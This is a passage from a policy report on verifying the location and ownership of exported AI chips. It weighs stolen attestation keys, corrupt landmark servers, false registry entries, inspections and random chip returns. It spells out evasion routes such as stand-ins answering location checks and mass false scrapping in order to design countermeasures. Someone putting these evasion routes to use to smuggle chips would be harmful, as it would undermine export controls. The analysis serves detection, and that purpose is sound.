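| Certificates for new chips | The identity of a chip | A registry may accept chips that don't exist | A stand-in near the landmark passes |
| Verdicts | A pass for a check that never happened | Any transfer that relied on the verdict looks sound | The official sees a valid reply where there was none |
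| Reference measurements | Approval of altered firmware | Little direct effect | The chip's own statements become unreliable |
| Inventory reports | A report from Nvidia | The inventory log is false | Any location in the report is false |

The certificate-signing key is the most dangerous to lose because, unlike a key copied from one chip, it can be used to impersonate any number of chips. With it, the Malaysian firm could send 60 chips to Shenzhen and have stand-ins near Kuala Lumpur answer the location checks for all 60, at little extra cost per chip.

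A registry could make this harder by storing each chip's public key, the half of the key pair that others use to check its signatures, before Nvidia sells the chip. It would then reject a new key under an old serial number, and an invented chip wouldn't match any recorded sale. The keys would need to be stored where a thief inside Nvidia couldn't change them.

Once Nvidia discovers that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the affected certificates, but this also hurts honest owners whose chips depend on them. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that these users stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. At the average of $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, replacing 1,000 chips would cost $34 million. If many customers' chips depended on the same certificate, Nvidia would have a strong reason to look for another solution first, and the thief could keep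 using the key in the meantime.

### How long stolen keys have gone unnoticed

Intruders have obtained this kind of signing power before, including from Nvidia. DigiNotar, in the first column below, was a Dutch company that issued website certificates.

| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Nvidia, 2022 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruders gained | The ability to issue website certificates | Two certificates for signing software, with their keys | A key for signing proof that a user has logged in |
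| Known scale | At least 531 false certificates | Criminals signed malware with the stolen certificates | Mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations |
| Time to discovery | About a month for the company, ten weeks for the public | Nvidia learned of the break-in on February 23; the date of entry is not public | About a month |
| Who noticed | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user in Iran | Nvidia; outside researchers found the malware | The US State Department |

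DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19, 2011, and revoked the false certificates it knew about. An outside security audit concluded that none remained, but it had missed one for Google. The security firm Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered that certificate in August, which exposed the users' email to interception. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

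The certificates stolen from Nvidia were for signing Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the intruders obtained the keys behind chip attestation. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. A stolen key can therefore remain useful long after its certificate expires if other people's computers don't check the date.

In the Microsoft case, intruders whom the US government linked to China used a signing key from 2016 to read the email of several people, including the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 by examining its own access logs. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported on the case in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key.

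Three well-known cases suggest that a theft could stay hidden for weeks, which is longer than a shipment from Malaysia to China takes, but the official can't use them to estimate how likely a theft is in any given year. In two of the three, somebody outside the company exposed misuse that the company had missed. BIS could expose such misuse only if it had its own records to examine.

### A corrupt verification service or landmark

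An intruder or insider who controls the attestation service could make it pass stand-ins or fail genuine chips without stealing a key, because the service signs its own verdicts. The ownership record would stay the same, but the verdict could no longer support any transfer that relied on it. Nvidia runs the service in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps out other programs. This makes tampering harder, but the enclave still runs Nvidia's code, and its verdicts can be wrong if the reference measurements or revocation lists it receives are wrong.

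A dishonest operator can only add delay, but a corrupt landmark server can report a time that is too short. If a corrupt landmark in Singapore reported 5 milliseconds for a chip in Shenzhen, the verifier would place the chip within 500 km of Singapore. This error would not affect the ownership record unless the registry copied the chip's address from the location result.

More landmarks help only if they can fail independently. Suppose three landmarks have separate owners, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If one company owns all three and there is a 5% chance that its leadership corrupts them all, the chance is 5%, and it would still be 5% with 100 landmarks. The extra servers protect against a congested line or a broken machine, but they share administrators, software and a list of server positions, so the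 official should count them as one source of evidence.

### How many dishonest landmarks a check can tolerate

Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, designed a location check for blockchain networks, where the servers doing the timing may be as dishonest as the device. Each server times many messages and keeps the shortest round trip, which it converts into the greatest distance the device could be from the server. It then calculates how far the device could be from its claimed location in each direction:

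*R* = √(*D*² − *c*² sin² *α*) − *c* cos *α*

Here *D* is the greatest distance the timing allows, *c* is the distance from the server to the claimed location, and *α* is the angle between the direction being considered and the direction straight away from the server. For the landmark in Singapore, 315 km from Kuala Lumpur, a reply in 5 milliseconds gives *D* = 500 km. The chips could then be up to 185 km from Kuala Lumpur away from Singapore, 388 km to either side, or 815 km toward and past Singapore.

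A dishonest server helps a smuggler by reporting too short a time, which makes *R* too small. The method therefore discards the smallest values in each direction. If it allows for three dishonest servers out of ten, it discards the three smallest values and uses the fourth. At least one of those four values came from an honest server, and honest values are never smaller than the true distance. The fourth value is at least as large as that honest one, so the device can't be farther away than the fourth value. This makes the location less precise, because the method may also discard good measurements.

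The designer has to choose the allowance in advance. Converting times into distances without trusting any particular server also requires most servers to be honest. If most are, Sheng and colleagues report that the conversion stays more than 95% accurate when dishonest servers inflate their distances. They illustrate this with a model in which delay is proportional to distance, plus random noise, but real networks are less regular.

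In tests with 450 servers, the method placed about 45% of honest devices within 100 km of their claimed location and about 95% within 1,000 km. An accuracy of 1,000 km is enough to rule out China for a site near Kuala Lumpur. These figures measure how precisely the method places honest devices, not how often it detects false location claims. All five authors work for Witness Chain and had built the method into a working service, so an independent test would be valuable.

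The guarantee assumes that dishonest servers are scattered at random, which fails if one owner runs many of them. If one body runs four of the ten landmark servers and three others run two each, an allowance for three dishonest servers covers the corruption of any one of the smaller bodies but not of the largest. No allowance would work if Nvidia ran all ten. Whoever sets up the network should make the allowance at least as large as the biggest owner's share, and keep that share well below half.

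The method also assumes that nobody can forge signatures. If a thief had Nvidia's certificate-signing key, a stand-in near Kuala Lumpur could reply in the chip's place. Ten honest landmarks would time those replies correctly, and their measurements would wrongly place the chip near Kuala Lumpur.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose checking a chip's location through a private 5G cell at the site, run by a licensed carrier or similar independent firm, never the chip's owner. Each chip would contain a 5G radio and report the cell it was using, and the verifier would compare this with the carrier's records. A carrier has no chip sales to protect, and its records would come from neither Nvidia nor the operator. In simulations, the design's timing check rejected every attempt to relay replies from 300 km away, but the simulations did not include the comparison with the carrier's records. The design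 requires new chips, so it can't help with the Malaysian firm's first 1,000 chips.

### When the company is coerced or would rather not look

A government with power over Nvidia or its staff could order the company to approve certain chips, change a sales entry or conceal a failed check. Such an order could make both records wrong at once, and every signature would still be valid. Malaysia might worry about this as much as BIS does, since it cannot independently check what an American company says about chips in Malaysia. There is no public evidence that any government has given Nvidia such an order.

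A commercial motive could weaken both records without anyone falsifying anything. Nvidia could test only the customers that cooperate, set a generous time limit, or accept the first explanation for a missing reply. Errors in the ownership record would then stay uncorrected, and few chips would fail the location check.

Nvidia has some reason to behave this way. A finding of diversion can lose Nvidia a customer and raise questions about earlier sales. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company has opposed tighter export controls. A seller's liability also depends on what it knew, so looking closely is legally risky, though so is ignoring warning signs.

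Nvidia also has good reasons to look for smuggled chips. It faces legal penalties and questions from Congress, and it could lose foreign markets if lawmakers decide that nobody can control where its chips go. It put Megaspeed, a very large buyer, on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Under the November measures, a new chief compliance officer reports to the board as well as to the chief executive. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that a new team will assess the national security risk of products, services and customers.

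Honest checks could even help sales. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, as saying his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. If BIS gave weight to good location results in licensing decisions, Nvidia would profit from making those results credible.

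None of this shows how carefully Nvidia looks for diversion. The number of chips Fleet Intelligence covers measures its reach, but not how much diversion it finds. More useful figures would be the number of chips that failed a check or stopped responding, how many of those cases Nvidia reported to BIS, and how long it took to report them.

### Verification without Nvidia's word

BIS can reduce its dependence on the verdict by asking for the chip's signed report and checking it on its own computers. It would need Nvidia's root certificate, the reference measurements and the revocation lists. The IETF, an internet standards body, has a wiki page that explains how anyone can download the reference measurements from Nvidia.

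Intel offers a separate verifier that can check Nvidia chips locally instead of sending the evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, but it isn't fully independent because it still gets the reference measurements and revocation status from Nvidia. Comparing the two verifiers' verdicts would expose a false verdict on a sound report, but not a false reference measurement or a forged chip certificate, since both verifiers would accept them. BIS should therefore keep its own dated copies of everything it downloads, so that it can detect later changes by Nvidia or an intruder.

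Split custody protects the root key itself. Several people each hold one part of what is needed to use the key, and a set number of them must act together. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, normally requires at least three of seven trusted outsiders to take part before the root key for those names can be used. Nvidia could require three of five custodians, including one from an independent body, so that a single thief or dishonest employee could not use the key alone.

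Split custody works for a root key, which Nvidia needs only rarely. The keys that certify new chips have to be available whenever a factory is running, so custodians can't meet for each signature. Nvidia could limit the damage from a theft by making each of these keys expire quickly and certify only a fixed number of chips. Split custody also offers little protection against coercion if all the custodians live under the same government, or against a management that chooses not to investigate.

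An outside audit is the best remedy for that last problem, provided the auditor examines more than written procedures. DigiNotar's outside auditors failed to find the certificate that mattered most in July 2011. An auditor at Nvidia should visit some of the landmark servers to confirm their positions, recheck a random sample of signed reports, and compare the number of certificates issued with the number of chips made. BIS should choose the auditor, even if Nvidia pays.

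The auditor should also compare the raw logs with what Nvidia told BIS. Suppose 60 of the Malaysian firm's chips stopped responding to location checks in March and Nvidia reported it within a week. The official could then ask the firm where the chips were while they were still easier to trace. If the auditor discovered the lapse in the logs in December and Nvidia had never told BIS, the official would have reason to doubt the clean results for Nvidia's other customers too.

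## Judging the government registry

If Nvidia's verdict is correct, the official knows which chip replied and how far away it can be, but not whether anything is wrong. A chip within 500 km of Singapore raises no concern if its holder has a license for Kuala Lumpur, but may have been diverted if the license was for São Paulo. The official would check this in the registry, which lists each chip's authorized location and which chips should reply. An error in either record carries over into the location check.

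Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about site visits. Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. They add that a rough idea of the total number of chips can still help, because an inspector may see that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

Some location results are informative without the registry. If a chip replied very quickly to a landmark server in Hong Kong, it would have to be in or near southern China, even if the registry listed it in Malaysia. The location check depends most on the registry when a chip does not reply at all.

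### A thousand chips marked as scrapped

Suppose BIS has granted the Malaysian firm its license for 2,000 more chips, so the firm now has 3,000. It secretly sends 1,000 of them to Shenzhen, where the new users keep them off any network the verifier can reach. Somebody then marks those 1,000 as scrapped in the registry.

| | Accurate registry | 1,000 chips wrongly marked as scrapped |
|---|---|---|
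| Chips that should answer | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips that answer | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips missing | 1,000 | 0 |
| What the official concludes | Investigate | All in order |

The measurement is the same in both columns, so an official can only use the registry entry to judge whether a missing report is a concern. Officials expect no report from the 1,000 chips and receive none, so the registry and the location checks agree. A random return request, in which BIS tells a firm to send in particular chips, would also miss them if BIS drew the serial numbers from the chips still listed as held.

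The size of the batch could give it away. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a firm with 3,000 chips would lose 13 or 14 a year, so 1,000 is about 74 times the normal number. Firms also have little reason to destroy working chips that cost $34,000 each, since they can sell them when they upgrade. BIS should treat any bulk scrapping as a warning and ask to see the remains. This would not catch smaller thefts. Working together, 70 such firms could hide 980 chips a year if each wrote off 14 extra, only roughly doubling its normal rate.

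### Four ways for a registry to fail

The false "scrapped" entries could have come from the firm or from somebody inside the registry, and an investigator would look for different traces in each case. Registries can also fail without any false entries.

| Failure | State of the entries | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The registry accepts a false filing | False from the first day, with proper paperwork behind them | A conflict with evidence that the filer did not write, such as a foreign customs record |
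| An insider or intruder alters an entry | True at first, false later | A change with no filing behind it, or a mismatch with an older copy |
| Nobody updates the registry | True once, now out of date | Many small errors, at honest firms as well as dishonest ones |
| Someone leaks the registry | Still true | Thefts at listed sites, or no sign at all |

A common safeguard against false filings is to make both the buyer and the seller confirm each sale. This catches honest mistakes and stops a seller from recording a sale of missing chips to a company that never received them. It does not help when the two collude. The Malaysian firm could choose a partner willing to lie, or set up a shell company as the buyer, and both would confirm a sale of 1,000 chips that had already gone to Shenzhen.

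The registry could also require the buyer to install the chips and have each one sign a message, which would prove that the buyer has access to working chips. This requirement is impractical for a reseller that never unpacks the chips, and it does not show who controls the buyer.

Late updates are a problem even if everybody is honest. Suppose 12% of chips change hands or move each year, and each report arrives a month late. On any given day, about 1% of the entries are wrong. A registry of one million chips would then have 10,000 wrong entries, and 1,000 diverted chips would be hard to pick out among them. Honest firms would also fail location checks because their chips had moved before the reports arrived, and officials who see many of these false alarms may stop following them up.

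Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a rule with roughly this delay in a report for the Center for a New American Security. Companies would have to notify BIS within a month of beginning a transaction if it changes the location or ownership of more than 100 controlled chips and involves a foreign place or company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. The threshold spares small buyers from filing, but a smuggler could also avoid filing by moving 1,000 chips in ten lots of 100, unless BIS counted linked transfers together.

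A leak would leave both records correct, so it would give the official no reason to doubt the Malaysian file. But it would reveal to thieves which buildings hold the most valuable chips, so BIS would have to warn the listed sites.

### The agency that would probably run it

The US has no central chip registry yet, so an official can judge this weakness only indirectly, from the state of the agency that would probably run one and from what has happened to other registers. Under most proposals, that agency would be BIS.

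The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown, but it is small for its task. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that it had no long-term workforce plan. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) requested $303 million for 2026. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that BIS got $235 million and has asked for $450 million for 2027. The enforcement figures below come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the July 2026 testimony of BIS's head.

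| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that these resources were "spread too thin" and that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The workload supports him, though an agency head asking for money has a reason to say this. BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after delivery, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product. The 370 random inspections needed to test sites whose two records agree would take up a fifth of that number.

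The information systems are a bigger worry for a registry. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relayed complaints from current and former staff that the main databases they used "crash routinely" (*Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*). Analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel. That account is four years old, but in May 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to BIS about its "antiquated core technologies, software, and databases" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026).

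Banks gave an example of what BIS can miss. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, arranged to get millions of chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another firm, Sophgo. According to a Reuters report he cites, a company that takes products apart for analysis found the evidence and alerted TSMC, and BIS learned of the arrangement only when TSMC reported it.

A House committee approved a bill in April 2026 to modernize BIS's systems and improve their security. It would authorize $25 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026). Money alone may not be enough. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) reports that the cost of the department's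 new financial system had risen from $341 million to at least $410 million, and that one bureau would adopt the system three years late. It also reports that many of the department's software systems are more than 30 years old and no longer supported.

The same report lists cybersecurity as the Commerce Department's top management challenge. Auditors rate five areas of security from 1 to 5, and only levels 4 and 5 count as mature. In fiscal year 2024, Commerce scored 3 for recovering from attacks and 2 for the other four areas, including detection, which matters most for finding an altered entry. The scores cover the whole department, so BIS could be better or worse than average.

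A registry is also useless if nobody acts on it. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, an anonymous former official alleges that Commerce enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that the department's directors did nothing. By contrast, Kessler testified that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Both accounts could be true, since large fines for old cases are little evidence of what happened to new leads.

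### Break-ins at Commerce and at other registers

Intruders have broken into computers at BIS itself. A Commerce manager told Congress in 2007 that the department had discovered an intrusion in July 2006, according to FCW's *Lawmakers press State, Commerce on cyber break-ins* (2007). CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department* reports that BIS had to replace hundreds of computers and turn off internet access. An internal email described successful overnight attacks on unattended workstations. The agency said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised its data, according to *Hackers Target Commerce Dept. Computers*.

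Commerce also confirmed a breach at one of its bureaus in December 2020, during the SolarWinds campaign, in which intruders hid malicious code in software updates. In 2023, the intruders with the stolen Microsoft key read the Commerce Secretary's email. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a license or export record in any of the three incidents. The incidents show that capable intruders can get into the department's computers, but access to email doesn't necessarily let an intruder change a database.

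A closer parallel to a chip registry is FinCEN, the Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious transactions and some companies report their owners. In November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that intruders had gained access to a "limited subset" of its systems. It took some systems offline. It also gave filers whose reports were due between November 18 and December 29, including some companies that must report their owners, until December 30, according to RedState's *Treasury’s Financial Crime Watchdog Has a Breach* (2026). RedState is a partisan outlet, but it quotes the order.

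A missing ownership report for those six weeks is not grounds for suspicion. FinCEN has not said whether the intruders read or changed any reports, so there is no reason to think they intended this effect. But if BIS responded to an attack on a chip registry by suspending transfer reports, the attack could cause the same problem as the false "scrapped" entries without altering any entry.

The same month, intruders entered an FBI database of warrants and background checks that local and federal police share, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. A chip registry would also have many users, since every exporter, reseller and data center would need an account, and an intruder could try to steal any user's password.

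### Ships with false flags and false positions

Shipping has the same two kinds of evidence. A ship must be on the register of the country whose flag it flies, and most large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. Both failed for the oil tanker *Skipper*, which US forces seized off Venezuela in December 2025. Guyana's maritime authority said the ship was flying Guyana's flag without being on its register. Satellite images from the previous month showed the tanker at a Venezuelan oil terminal while its transponder reported a position elsewhere.

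Other operators have deceived the registration system itself. In 2021 C4ADS counted at least 11 ships involved in schemes to get fraudulent registrations from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Ships with a history of illicit trade could then broadcast a clean identity that matched the register.

The comparison with ships is too pessimistic about chips in some respects. A ship's transponder reports whatever position its crew enters, with no signature to prove who sent it. In a well-designed location check, the chip signs its reply and someone other than the operator times it, so the operator can't simply enter a false position. There are also many national ship registers, and fraudsters have run fake ones in the names of countries that never authorized them, whereas BIS would run a single chip registry that every exporter knew.

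Satellites can photograph a tanker at an oil terminal but not a chip inside a building, so the evidence that exposed the *Skipper* has no equivalent for chips. Hiding the *Skipper* also took two separate lies, one about its flag and one about its position, while the smuggler with the 1,000 "scrapped" chips needs only one.

### Logs that outsiders can check

One remedy is to keep the registry as an append-only log, to which BIS can add entries but from which it can't remove or change any without leaving evidence. Corrections go in as new entries. A hash tree lets outsiders check that BIS has kept to this:

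1. The registry's software computes a hash of each entry, a short digest that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until only one hash is left. This is the root.
3. BIS publishes the root every day, and outsiders keep copies.
4. To prove that an entry is in the log, BIS hands over the entry and the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. The outsider recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. With a million entries this takes only 20 hashes.
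5. When the log grows, BIS supplies a similar short proof that the new tree still contains the whole of the old one.

Suppose entry 5 in a log of eight entries is dated March 1 and reads "held, Kuala Lumpur". In June an intruder changes it to "scrapped in January". This changes the hash of entry 5, then the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, then that of entries 5 to 8, and finally the root. Anyone who kept the root from March can see that someone has changed an earlier entry, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives the same hash.

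But it would be easier for the intruder to leave the old entry alone and add a new one that reads "scrapped in June". The log is designed to accept new entries, so the hash tree would stay consistent. To prevent this, BIS would have to require the holder's digital signature on every filing, so that the intruder would also need the Malaysian firm's key. But if the firm is the smuggler, it will sign the false report itself. The hash tree proves that an entry hasn't changed since it was filed, so it can't detect one that was false from the start.

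A corrupt registry could also show one log to auditors and another to licensing officials, each with its own consistent root. Outsiders have to compare the roots they receive to detect this. Engineers developed public logs of this kind for website certificates after the DigiNotar break-in, and web browsers now rely on them. Chip holdings are commercial secrets, so BIS would publish only the roots. It would also mix a secret random number into each entry before hashing it, so that a competitor who had obtained some of the hashes could not use them to test guesses about the entries.

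### Second approvals, copies and totals

Under two-person approval, one official enters a change and a second must accept it before it takes effect. This stops a lone corrupt employee or a thief with one stolen password. It fails if the second official approves everything, if both officials are corrupt, or if an intruder can bypass approval by editing the database directly. It also fails to catch a false filing that looks genuine, because both officials would accept it.

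The workload is manageable if BIS requires second approvals only for risky changes, such as scrapping a chip or moving it to another country. If 0.45% of chips are scrapped each year, a registry of one million chips would record 4,500 scrapped chips a year, or about 18 every working day. The second official should work in a different office and see the original filing, not just the first official's summary.

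Copies held by separate bodies protect against alteration only if each body receives the filings directly from the companies. If BIS sends out an updated copy every night, a false entry reaches every body's copy by morning. Export filings already go into a system that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all use, but the three agencies see the same filing. GAO found that BIS's license data are spread over several classified and unclassified systems, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). This makes the data hard for other agencies to access, and the systems weren't set up to check one another. Each additional copy also increases the risk of a leak.

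Reconciliation compares the registry with totals from other sources:

chips made = chips held + chips scrapped + chips in transit + chips unaccounted for.

Suppose manufacturers have made one million chips. The registry lists 960,000 as held, 5,000 as scrapped and 30,000 as in transit, which leaves 5,000 unaccounted for. If an intruder deletes the entries for 1,000 chips that a firm holds, the number unaccounted for rises to 6,000 and somebody may notice. If he marks those chips as scrapped instead, the registry lists 959,000 as held and 6,000 as scrapped, and the number unaccounted for stays at 5,000. Checking the registry against production totals can expose deleted or invented entries, but not false scrapping. To detect that, BIS would have to count the scrapped chips, by collecting them or getting receipts from recyclers that the holder does not control.

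BIS could get the production total fairly easily. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible BIS registry before the 2024 election, noted that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Both design chips that other companies manufacture, so BIS could also ask the factories for their own count.

Customs totals are harder to use. US export filings show how many chips left for Malaysia, Malaysian import records show how many arrived, and the registry shows how many should still be there. If the export and import totals agree but the registry total is lower, some chips have probably gone on to another country. Most smuggled chips travel through third countries in this way, and the former BIS official Matt Borman said in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) that BIS could use more information about controlled goods leaving those countries.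 CBS News cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. With a range that wide, the existing totals can't help find a missing batch of 1,000.

### A registry outside government

An international non-profit body could run the registry instead of BIS. The main argument is that foreign companies and governments might report to it more willingly. Convergence Analysis expected US allies to resist if Washington made companies around the world report their transfers, because the allies would see this as American surveillance. A separate body would also keep the registry apart from the licenses, so an intruder at BIS could not change both. Fees could cover its costs. A fee of $34 on a $34,000 chip would raise $34 million from a million chips, more than the annual sum in the House bill for all of BIS's systems.

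Some supporters would go further and publish every entry. Researchers, journalists and competitors could then look for errors, and a firm that claimed to have scrapped 1,000 chips would have to make that claim publicly. But thieves could also use the entries to find chips. Publishing the holder and country but not the building would keep much of the benefit.

The main objection is that a non-profit has no power to make anyone tell the truth, whereas BIS can refuse a license, impose fines and refer cases to prosecutors. A private body could require a refundable deposit instead. At 5% per chip, the Malaysian firm would have $1.7 million at stake on 1,000 chips, but that is little compared with the $34 million the chips are worth. Fees and deposits would also come largely from the chip industry, which could give Nvidia influence over one more part of the system. Nor is a private body necessarily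 safer from intruders, since DigiNotar, a private company, was hacked.

It would probably be better to divide the work between BIS and an outside body. BIS would keep the legal duty to report and the power to punish, while the outside body would receive its own copy of every signed filing, publish the roots and compare the totals. If an intruder at BIS marked the Malaysian firm's 1,000 chips as scrapped, the outside copy would still list them as held, and the official would see the conflict. But if the firm had filed the false report itself, both copies would list the chips as scrapped, and the official would still have to ask for the physical chips.

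## Choosing further checks that do not share the weakness

Asking for the physical chips would expose an owner who falsely reported them as scrapped, but it would not expose a front company, which can hand over every chip that BIS names. Other checks also miss some problems. The official with the Malaysian file should therefore start from the suspected weakness and pick a check whose result would change if that weakness were real.

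The table shows the results of this test for eight checks. "Yes" means the check can expose the failure even though the ownership record and the location check agree.

| Further check | Colluding operator | Front company | Compromised attestation service | Compromised registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection with a powered-on identity test | Yes, if inspectors choose the machines | No: the chips are there | Partly: inspectors see real machines but need the chipmaker's data to identify them | Partly: a full count helps, a check of listed chips does not |
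| Remote video | Partly: the operator's staff control the scene | No: the chips are there | Partly: video shows machines but not whether their keys are genuine | Partly: only a large surplus or shortage shows |
| Random return of chips | Yes, if the operator can't fetch them back in time | No: the front returns them | Partly: experts can examine the chip itself | No, if BIS draws the numbers from the registry |
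| Audit of customer checks | No: auditors read the seller's files, not the site | Partly: it catches careless sellers, not well-made fronts | No: it involves no chips | Partly: the seller's files may show a sale that the registry lacks |
| Audit of cloud usage | Partly: the operator writes the logs | Partly: it can find the user, unless the user is also a front | No: bills don't show whether a signature is genuine | Partly: customers may use more chips than the registry lists |
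| Customs and trade data | Partly: they show exports that somebody declared truthfully | Partly: they show re-exports, not chips that stay | Partly: they need no keys, but miss undeclared goods | Partly: totals reveal only large gaps |
| Power or satellite evidence | Partly: it reveals large removals | No: a front uses the same power | Partly: it needs no keys, but misses small removals | Partly: it reveals only large gaps |
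| Paid whistleblowers | Yes, if a technician talks | Yes, if an accountant talks | Partly: an outside thief leaves no insider to talk | Partly: for the same reason |

Inspections, video and returns all test where the chips are, so they can't catch a front company that keeps its chips near Kuala Lumpur. They are also the checks people usually mean when they propose to "verify" an export.

Avellar and Grunewald rate how hard most of these methods are to evade. They assume three kinds of opponent: state-linked organizations with ample resources, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade, and "medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it.

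| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High | Inspectors' time and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, during setup only | Cameras and a secure video link |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Moderate | Staff time on both sides |
| Random return | High | Moderate | Shipping, secure storage, trained embassy staff |
| Audit of customer checks | Medium | Low | Auditors and data services |
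| Audit of cloud usage | Medium | Moderate | Compiling and checking usage records |
| Location check | High | Low | Firmware and landmark servers |

The two researchers based their ratings on judgment rather than tests, and only the location check has a price in dollars. The "high" rating for inspections can't apply to every case their definition covers, because a buyer that uses a shell company may leave its chips where the license says.

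### What inspectors should do on site

The inspection that Avellar and Grunewald describe has four steps:

1. The company sends BIS or an auditor its license, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and delivery logs.
2. Inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and read the serial numbers of a random sample.
3. They take photographs that carry the time and position, and copy the matching inventory entries.
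4. They report any discrepancies, which BIS can use when the company next applies for a license.

If BIS asks an operator for a rack map, the operator will know that a visit is coming. To keep visits unannounced, BIS would have to collect rack maps from every site on a fixed schedule, whether or not it planned an inspection.

Serial numbers alone prove little, as the alleged staging with replica servers showed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading them first and then confirming them with a signed statement from powered-on chips, although this takes longer. The inspector should choose the machines, disconnect them from outside networks so that a chip in Shenzhen can't respond in place of a replica, and send each chip a fresh random number from the inspector's own computer.

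A stand-in device could still pass this test if someone had stolen the chipmaker's certificate-signing key. The inspector could make the deception harder by opening the machine and giving it a calculation that only the real model could finish in time.

Inspectors who rely on the registry alone will look only for the chips it lists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in Iraq, where its early approach relied heavily on visits to individual facilities and helped to leave a secret weapons program undetected. The agency afterwards began to plan its checks around everything it knew about a country. Chip inspectors should likewise bring the export filings and the chipmaker's shipping list as well as the registry.

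### What video can replace

Cameras let an auditor check the machines without travelling to the site. In one version, fixed cameras send encrypted video straight to the auditor. Each camera holds its own secret key, so the auditor can tell which device made a recording. Each is in view of another camera, so tampering with one shows on the other's video. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the machines, so that an operator would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once.

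The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. Data centers would probably have to use something weaker, because nobody sells the agency's cameras commercially.

In a guided tour, the site's staff carry the camera while the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code just sent to them. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or a video that AI generates in real time.

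Even if a video call is genuine, the server it shows may be fake. The auditor could ask the chip to sign a random number during the call, but the answer would travel over the operator's network and might come from a chip in another building. Timing the answer from a nearby landmark would limit how far away the chip could be, but the video check would then depend on the location check. Video is therefore better for following up an inspection than for replacing the first one.

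### Calling chips in

In a random return, BIS picks serial numbers and tells the holder to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff there check the chips for swapped labels and replicas, then send them back. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

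They argue that the short deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country. This is persuasive if the Malaysian firm has sold its chips to somebody in Shenzhen who won't give them back, but less so if the firm controls the Shenzhen site, because it could fly the chips to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours. BIS could close much of this gap by requiring each named chip to answer a landmark server within minutes of the request, before anyone unplugs it.

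A laboratory can also examine a returned chip. If someone other than the chipmaker had stored the chip's hardware fingerprint before the sale, laboratory staff could identify it without trusting the chipmaker's keys. Tee and Happel have shown this only in small-scale tests, so it is a possibility for later.

### How many chips to test

Suppose 5% of a large fleet is missing. Each random draw then has a 95% chance of picking a chip that is present, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip in *n* draws is

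1 − 0.95ⁿ.

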